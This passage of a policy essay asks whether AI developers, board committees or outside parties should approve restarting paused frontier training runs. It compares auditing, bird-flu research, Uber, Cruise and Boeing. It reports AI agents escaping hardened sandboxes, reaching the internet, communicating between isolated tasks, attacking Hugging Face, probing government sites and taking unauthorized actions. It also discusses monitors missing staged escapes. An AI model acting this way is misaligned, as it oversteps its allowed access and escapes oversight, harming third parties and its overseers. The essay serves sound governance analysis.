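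Much less is known about what the committee did during the pauses, beyond receiving briefings. It is not public whether the committee voted on the August or October restart. Сизов reported that, as of early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what he thought of the company's approach to safety.

Christiano had been on the committee for three weeks when OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents it used to attack its own defenses escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A committee with a vote could have asked for evidence that each fix worked and for a second round of attacks.

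The directors may have done that in private. But Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders so far have no such evidence of the committee's part in either restart.

The trustees' role in Anthropic's restarts is just as obscure. Since April, Anthropic has had to brief the LTBT regularly, but it is unclear whether trustees heard about the summer restart beforehand. Because pretraining is delayed, Anthropic could easily improve on this by asking the trustees to approve the restart planned for January and then publishing their answer.

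### Staff who leave and staff who object

A safety team's veto does little good if its members keep leaving. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Axios did not give their reasons, so we can't assume they all left in protest. But under OpenAI's September guidelines, the head of safety is one of the people who can veto a run, and a successor a few weeks into the job may find it harder to refuse the chief scientist.

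Management can also reorganize a safety team, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether this has happened. Constantin, for example, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. A company serious about giving its safety team a veto would need to require the board's consent before anyone dissolved the team, cut its budget or replaced its head.

Departures put pressure on a company. Andrew Freedman, cofounder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development. That same week, news emerged that Altman had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.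 *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked OpenAI's more cautious tone to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the company's security disclosures.

Researchers who resign to protest a restart give up their jobs, and they can object this way only once. Their departure also leaves the company with fewer people who would object to the next restart. With a veto, they could stay and block the restart themselves.

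In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many remaining employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

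People close to the models were more worried than their companies' products would suggest, which is some evidence for giving safety staff more power. But it doesn't show that staff would agree on when to restart, since some thought the problems were fixable and others thought training should stop altogether. A named group with a vote is better placed to make that decision than a worried workforce. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay six days after the Axios report, but it is not known whether employees' doubts contributed to the delay.

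The change in staff mood may matter more to the board than to the safety team. In 2023, staff almost unanimously backed a chief executive whom the board had removed. In 2026, employees of several leading developers signed the letter urging the industry to pace itself. Directors who refused a restart now might have the support of much of their staff, though nobody has tested this. Signing a letter about the whole industry is also easier than accepting a delay at one's own company.

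### Protecting people who report a bad restart

Staff who see a restart going wrong may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. Schuett suggests that they could take their concerns to internal auditors, because auditors answer to the board rather than to the manager whose decision is in question. In his example, an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway.

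Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026. Under a policy it published the next month, employees can also ask informally whether something might violate its scaling policy. This is useful for restarts, because the restart rules are so vague that an employee may not know whether there is a violation to report.

California's Senate Bill 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Both of OpenAI's pauses were much shorter than a quarter, so directors could learn of a warning long after the restart it concerned.

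These protections shield the whistleblower, but they don't stop the company from restarting the run the next morning. The company could agree to delay a restart for, say, 48 hours whenever a member of the safety team objects in writing, so that the board committee can hear the objection. One employee could then delay the restart by two days, which seems short compared with the weeks that these pauses have lasted. The company would need to limit repeat objections on the same grounds.

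### How quickly insiders can act

The best practical argument for keeping the decision inside the company is that its staff are already there when something goes wrong. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its most serious monitoring alerts go directly to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm. An off-site auditor could not do this, though OpenAI's own staff were slow to do it in September.

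These teams can therefore stop a run on their own authority, but no published rule requires their consent before it restarts. An executive may overrule an engineer who paused a run. Requiring the teams' consent would extend a power they already have. The need for it is likely to recur, since OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

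Speed is much more valuable for stopping than for restarting. If staff stop a run an hour late, a model may spend that hour inside somebody else's network, whereas restarting a day late delays the company's work by a day. The need for fast reactions is therefore a good reason to let employees halt work without asking anyone, but a weak reason to prefer insiders for the decision to resume.

A better reason to give insiders the decision is that they can inspect a training environment without negotiating permission or exposing the company's secrets to another organization. Freedman told Axios that how long the companies' efforts would last, and how robust they would be, depended on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. A committee whose members had no stake in the company could reduce the influence of market pressures, but even with inside access it would have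 as much difficulty as management in telling whether a model was aligned.

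## The case for requiring an outside party's approval

An independent committee may stand up to management, but it is still part of the company, and most of the people a bad restart could hurt are outside the company. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models in July, yet Hugging Face staff had to find and contain the intrusion. Supporters of outside approval argue that even if managers are honest and know their own systems best, a developer will tend to accept more risk than the public would, because it gets much of the benefit of restarting but bears only a small part of the harm if the restart goes wrong.

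Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), three years before he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board. He expected good scaling policies to reduce risk a great deal, but he did not consider them a substitute for regulation, and he thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to choose for themselves.

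### How much risk each side would accept

Some invented figures illustrate how much the developer's stakes could differ from society's. Suppose that restarting a training run now, instead of waiting, is worth $1 billion to the developer and $2 billion to society as a whole, because customers benefit too. If the run causes a disaster, society loses $10 trillion, but the developer loses at most $100 billion, which is everything it has.

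The developer gains $1 billion from restarting and would lose $100 billion in a disaster, so it comes out ahead on average, and will restart, if the chance of disaster is below 1%. Society gains $2 billion but would lose $10 trillion, so it comes out ahead on average only if the chance is below 0.02%. The developer would accept fifty times as much risk as society.

| Chance of disaster (illustration) | Average result for the developer | Average result for society |
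|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Gains $0.99 billion | Gains $1 billion |
| 0.5% | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $48 billion |
| 2% | Loses $1 billion | Loses $198 billion |

The most important case is the middle row, where the developer could restart at a risk of 0.5% without anyone there lying or misreading a test. Better tests would not help, because even if everyone agreed on the figure, the developer would still want to go ahead and the public would still want it to wait.

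One reason to set the limit as low as 0.02% is that developers make many such decisions. About 800 restarts, each with an independent 0.02% risk, would carry a combined risk of about 15%, which is the chance of losing control over AI that Christiano estimated for the next three years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

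The weakest assumption is the $100 billion cap. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders have far more than that to lose. If a disaster would wipe out the whole company, its limit falls to about 0.07%, only about three times society's. A very valuable company therefore has good reason to be careful, at least if its leaders expect a disaster to ruin it.

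The cost to society is just as uncertain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is well below $10 trillion, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

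Managers may also care about people outside the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. If the developer in the illustration gave everyone else's gains and losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own, its limit would drop from 1% to about 0.1%, which is still five times what society would accept.

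Making developers pay for all the harm they cause could also close the gap, but a developer can't pay damages of $10 trillion, and insurance might not help much. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei has argued that liability should stay but is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that liability does not align companies' incentives with the public's.

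### What a developer gains by restarting

Anthropic's filings for its stock market debut are the best public evidence of how much money a developer has at stake in its schedule. Each of its seven cofounders holds about 240 million shares, worth about $14 billion before the offering, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Kanchwala's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* put each stake at $27 billion to $29 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. At the actual valuation of $1.5 trillion, each stake would be worth roughly $21 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $200 million. One of them, Amodei, would decide on a restart together with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

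The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but Kanchwala notes that the pledges are not binding. A founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion, and may also want the donated shares to be worth as much as possible.

Outside investors would find it hard to force an early restart. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, and that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. But this arrangement also leaves a lot of power with people who have billions of dollars at stake. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

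Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it decided to restart reinforcement learning after its summer pause, though there is no evidence that the sale influenced the decision. It submitted a confidential draft of its filing for the offering on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). By September 1, after a halt of several weeks, it had resumed most of the training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Together with a private placement, the offering raised about $107 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

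Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that OpenAI will probably go public in 2027. The company may therefore be trying to impress investors when it makes its next few decisions about pausing and restarting.

Computing power is the largest expense. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. A partial pause would idle only some of the machines, and the company could put many of them to other uses. But it has also committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and it owes much of this even if it uses little of the capacity.

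A bill that Anthropic must pay whether or not it restarts still gives it a reason to restart, because it needs income to pay the bill and new models bring in income. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors. Its lenders and backers add to the pressure. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and interest compounds at 9% a year on notes of up to $42 billion that cover rent on Broadcom's chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

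A rival's release during a pause could quickly hurt the paused developer. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave at short notice. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider a listed Anthropic slow and "too safe", even if Anthropic had made the right decision.

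But Anthropic is not desperate for money. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it could easily afford a pause of several weeks. It announced its pretraining delay less than two weeks after going public, when a nervous company might have kept quiet. The filings show that Anthropic has a motive to restart early, but other industries offer better evidence of how often such motives change decisions.

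### Passing on the tenth try

Self-certification would have another weakness even if the company's interests matched the public's. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a safety check wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time. If the company runs the check ten times and the results are independent, the chance that an unsafe system passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A company can mistake a lucky pass for a successful repair without cheating. Its engineers test a repaired training environment, see it fail, make another repair and test again. If none of the repairs has worked, each new test is another chance to pass by luck. When the environment finally passes, the engineers will naturally credit their latest repair.

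The company could compensate for repeated tries by making the check stricter. Each try would need a false-pass rate of about 0.5% to keep the overall chance of a false pass near 5% over ten tries. But the company has to set that rate before it starts, and anyone judging the result has to know how many tries there were. Real tests can also all miss the same problem, so an unsafe system may pass on the first try and every later one.

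Developers usually control what outsiders learn about failed attempts, so someone who reads only that a system passed can't tell whether it passed on the first try or the tenth. Amodei conceded the general point that developers control disclosure in September, when he said of Anthropic's safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this remark in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

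An observer with access to the full test records could solve that part of the problem without the power to block the restart. That power matters after the ninth failure, when a company losing money every day may decide that one more test is enough. An outside approver could insist on a different kind of test or a longer trial.

Outside approval is a weaker safeguard if a developer can take its evidence to several auditors in turn. If each of three auditors has an independent 5% chance of approving an unsafe restart, the chance that at least one will approve it is about 14%. A developer would therefore have to name its approver before a pause begins and give up the right to replace it after a refusal.

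### What outsiders would control

People who want a larger role for outsiders disagree about what that role should be. Under METR's 2023 outline, outsiders could only verify and criticize. Christiano went a little further that year. He considered the requirement that Anthropic's board approve changes to its scaling policy "much better than nothing", but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. The same reasoning applies to a restart, although he was discussing policy changes. He also thought governments might require stronger protections before developers trained larger models.

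Amodei's position changed a great deal during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, either a government agency or private organizations authorized by the government. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. This power would not have applied to the restarts that followed in the summer, because those concerned training rather than deployment.

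In September he proposed that every leading developer host embedded evaluators, as banks sometimes host their regulators. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. In November he proposed that the government be able to block training and internal use too. He also wanted companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model, though it is unclear whether resuming a halted run would count.

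Even the November proposal is weaker than outside approval in one respect. The developer can continue its run until the government notices the restart, decides that it is too dangerous and blocks it. The difference would have mattered in August, when OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before telling the public.

Anthropic's scaling policy comes closest to requiring an outside party's approval, because it would ultimately have third parties judge safety arguments. Anthropic says they should also decide which developers have to make these arguments, and that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new one for every release. This would also suit restarts, since an approver could focus on what had changed since the last analysis. But Anthropic is recommending this system for the whole industry, and has not promised to wait for anyone's approval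 in the meantime.

Other critics distrust AI developers but are less clear about whom they would trust instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the offering, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while quietly weakening its safety pledges. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety led the effort and more than 1,000 people have signed. The signers include Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of Hugging Face.

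The statement declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its attempt to amass power. It doesn't call for outside control, though people often treat it as if it did. Its claims are a reason not to let Anthropic certify itself, but the signers probably wouldn't agree on an approver, since they range from Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Guillaume Verdon, better known as the technology enthusiast Beff Jezos.

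| Proposal | Outsiders' role | Could they stop a restart of training? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Verify commitments and criticize | No |
| Christiano, 2023 | Independent oversight, backed by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Test models; the government can block deployment | No |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Watch from inside the company and report incidents | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government can block training and internal use as well | Yes, if the government acts |
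| Anthropic's policy, for the industry | Judge whether safety arguments are adequate | Yes, if work must wait for the judgment |

### Biased and overcautious approvers

Owning no shares in the developer does not make an outsider impartial. An auditor paid by the developer may want to be hired again. A safety organization may believe that the work should not happen at all. For example, Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the AI Futures Project wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A reviewer with that view might find something wrong with every request to restart.

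Governments have biases too, and Anthropic has particular reason to worry about them. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, but in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, Nolan reports. If the same government had controlled Anthropic's restarts, it could have blocked them for reasons unrelated to safety.

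Amodei would limit the government's blocking power to the four dangers on his June list and add protections against political favoritism. In November he also called for a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replied that contested judgment calls are probably unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. Despite "many huge problems", he supported the power because he thought it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

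Rules can also be biased in favor of the company that proposes them. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Unlike a large developer, a small one may be unable to afford a team to prepare evidence for an approver. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would help if their models were less dangerous.

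A harder problem is that an approver gains nothing from a timely restart. It will be blamed if it approves a run that ends in disaster, but hardly anyone will find out if it refuses a run that would have been safe. In the earlier illustration, an approver who cared only about avoiding blame would refuse even at a risk of 0.01%, which society ought to accept. Amodei makes a similar complaint about medicine. He writes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most drugs don't work and are often unsafe. He worries much less about slow regulation of AI, where he thinks the dangers are greater.

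In the illustration, stopping a restart with a 0.5% risk of disaster saves society $48 billion on average, while refusing a perfectly safe one costs it $2 billion. The approver could therefore wrongly refuse up to 24 safe restarts for every dangerous one it stopped without doing more harm than good. A refusal that delayed the work by only a week or two would cost less, so the approver could make even more mistakes.

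But this result assumes a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the worst outcome would cost society $500 billion, stopping the same restart saves only $0.5 billion on average. The approver would then have to stop more than four dangerous restarts for every safe one it refused. Outside approval is much easier to justify for a run that could produce a model no one could control than for one that could, at worst, lead to defaced websites.

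## Does self-interest distort the decision? Evidence from other fields

In other fields, people who judge their own work, or the work of whoever pays them, tend to judge it too favorably, often without meaning to deceive anyone. The size of this bias seems to depend on who pays them, who can refuse approval, and how soon mistakes are discovered. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on auditors. The rest comes from individual cases. Most of these are well known because something went wrong, but in a few, companies or scientists restrained themselves fairly well.

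### When a factory pays its own auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they ordinarily choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when they don't. Their sample was all 473 plants that the rule covered in two industrial regions. For two years, they put a randomly chosen half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

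- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a common pool. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 or so that plants in the ordinary system reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

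The researchers also sent engineers to some plants in the ordinary system to check the auditors' reports against actual emissions. For airborne particles, only 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Some auditors probably took no measurements, since an audit often cost less than the measurements would have.

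Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced such readings by about 80%. For a safety decision, the share of violations that pass matters more than the share of all readings that are false. The engineers found about 44% of readings in the ordinary system over the limit. If auditors never failed a compliant reading, they passed roughly 29/44, or 65%, of the violations. The same calculation gives about 14% for the new system.

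The plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut back. Part of this difference comes from a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

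Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the arrangement made the difference, not the auditors' character. Under the ordinary system, auditors needed certification, could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. These safeguards did little good while plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the results.

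The trial compared two ways of hiring outside auditors, so it is only indirect evidence about self-certification. But there is little reason to think a plant's own staff would have been more honest than the auditors it hired. The trial also suggests that a developer that picks and pays its own outside reviewer may get an opinion little more reliable than its own.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Random rechecking would be hard to copy for AI restarts because there are so few. If inspectors recheck a fifth of all reports, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, a reviewer who wrongly clears two restarts a year has only a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²). Somebody would have to recheck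 nearly every restart. Gujarat's engineers also had a legal limit and instruments to measure emissions against it, but there is no such limit or instrument for a model's readiness.

### Bias without dishonesty

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known their numbers were false. AI staff who clear a restart probably believe what they sign, so research on sincere bias may describe them better. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

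Eight percentage points is a modest difference, and both groups rejected most of the accounts. But these auditors had no real client, and a client paying a real fee might well have a larger effect. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form's title mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The researchers asked some auditors for their own view of the right accounting before asking whether they accepted the company's. This made no measurable difference, which suggests that procedural changes of this kind may not remove the bias.

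Their second experiment involved 112 people who were not professional auditors. Half played buyers or sellers of a company, and the other half advised them. Each adviser then privately estimated the company's value and earned extra money for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

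Advisers on a fixed fee were not clearly less biased than those whose pay depended on the sale price. The groups were small enough that Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a difference. Still, the result suggests that being on someone's side can bias people who have no money at stake. This is a problem for proposals to let directors or trustees who own no shares decide when to restart, because they might still want their company to succeed. Heavier penalties might not help much either, because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have.

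The accountants' cases resemble a restart decision only when the evidence is ambiguous, as with the nine disputed tests at Northfield, the invented company. If a monitor misses half of the staged escapes, a slight bias won't lead the developer to pass it. But exit conditions as vague as "adequate" safeguards allow many judgments that could go either way.

### A pause ended by the people who called it

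The closest parallel to a voluntary AI pause is a moratorium on some bird flu research. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The altered virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. Amid a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced on January 20, 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted the idea, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

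The researchers said that they needed to explain the benefits of their work, and that organizations and governments needed time to discuss how to handle it (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Neither aim involved testing whether the experiments were safe. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the pause until the authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for future work, and the researchers agreed. By October, the leading researchers had lost patience, and Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had made a final decision.

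On January 23, 2013, forty researchers declared the pause over, a little more than a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The researchers had explained the benefits of the work and described how laboratories could reduce the risks. The World Health Organization had issued safety recommendations, and authorities in several countries had reviewed the conditions for the research. The researchers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

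Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. The editors of *Nature* also wrote that an independent analysis was still lacking, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier said that everyone who had signed the letter announcing the pause had also signed the one ending it (MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*). Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the signers were all flu researchers and a year of public argument had apparently not led any of them to oppose a restart. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both experiments, also supported resuming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

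Research with American funding had to wait longer because the US government had not finished its rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was completing guidelines on which of these experiments to fund, and health officials were considering stricter security requirements for laboratories that handled the virus. In their letter, the researchers told colleagues not to restart in the United States, or elsewhere with American money, until the government had decided. Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his work that the NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait. Quoted in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Fouchier worried that the American decision might take years and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?"

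The funding rules came out four weeks later. They required a proposal for this kind of research to meet seven criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Officials above the agency that wanted to fund the work could refuse it. American-funded researchers, who had previously certified themselves, now needed someone else's approval. The government made this change through its control of funding, without passing a law, and the rules did not cover privately funded research.

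In 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding a wider group of virus experiments. This time it commissioned an independent analysis of the risks and benefits. A contractor delivered the analysis in April 2016, more than three years after the flu researchers had announced their own conclusion.

The flu researchers deserve some credit, though. They paused for six times as long as they had first promised, and they deferred to governments that were still undecided, including one whose slowness they resented. This shows that a profession can restrain itself for a while without a law. But the researchers had careers and grants at stake, and an AI company, which has shareholders, probably has stronger reasons to restart early. Even with weaker incentives, the researchers settled the question of risk themselves before anyone independent had examined it. AI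 developers also pay for most of their own research, so no government agency can hold up a restart just by withholding a grant.

### Uber and Cruise after their accidents

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber immediately chose to stop its tests in every city, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests there about a week later. Uber hired a law firm, LeClairRyan, to review its safety culture, and in November it published the firm's recommendations and its own internal review. In December, it restarted tests in Pittsburgh at low speeds, with two employees in the front seats instead of one. Pennsylvania's transportation department authorized the restart, although the state's testing guidelines were voluntary.

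The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot stop a company's tests, published its conclusions in November 2019, eleven months after the restart. It found that the car's operator had been looking at her phone and that Uber's safety culture was inadequate. Uber had earlier cut the operators in each car from two to one, evidently believing this was safe enough. The board thought the changes Uber made after the crash had begun to address its problems, so the restart may have been reasonable even though Uber did not wait for the board's conclusions.

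Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was slower to stop. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise kept its driverless cars running for three weeks, until California suspended its permits to operate them. Two days later, it chose to stop them in other states too. In November it also stopped driving cars with people at the wheel, although California had not required it to.

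Cruise commissioned two outside reviews and published them in January 2024. Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the car tried to pull over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise's leadership and its adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had intentionally misled them. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash. Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise paid for, judged the company's honesty less harshly than the prosecutors did.

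Cruise resumed supervised self-driving in Phoenix in the spring of 2024. It had not brought back driverless rides by December, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Uber and Cruise both stayed off the road for months, then restarted in stages with people in the cars. OpenAI's September halt lasted eleven days at most. Self-interest can evidently favor caution after a widely known accident, when a second one might put the company out of business. But Uber and Cruise could hardly have restarted in secret, because police, federal investigators and reporters were all interested in their cars. An AI developer can restart a training run without anyone outside noticing, as OpenAI did twice. The two car companies are therefore better evidence about restarts after public disasters than about restarts that outsiders wouldn't notice.

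### Boeing and the power to take certification back

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers do some of their own certification work on its behalf (AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*), and it can withdraw that permission. Under this program, Boeing employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX's design. Two of the jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people (AP's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025). Investigators blamed new flight software that Boeing had developed.

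Some Boeing employees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these employees said they perceived potential undue pressure. A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of them had known about a worrying simulator test and had not told the agency. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated, and considered the result catastrophic.

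In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. Issuing them is separate from approving a design, as Airways points out, so the 2019 decision did not directly address the problems with the MAX's software.

The FAA returned part of this authority on September 29, 2025, when Boeing and government inspectors began issuing certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This was a rough experiment, because both groups inspected planes from the same production lines. After eight months, the FAA had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both groups, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new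 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

That result is good evidence that a company can sometimes judge its own work about as well as an outsider can. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of inspectors and that its own authority depended on the outcome. Inspectors can also agree because they miss the same defects. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA had been issuing the certificates for every new MAX since 2019, so approval by an outsider had not prevented the failure. Investigators found that four bolts were missing, and interior trim would have hidden this from anyone inspecting the finished plane.

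FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said that with final checks delegated to Boeing, inspectors would now be able to look for defects earlier in manufacturing (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). This is a practical argument for delegation, since an approver who has to sign every form may have less time to look where the problems start.

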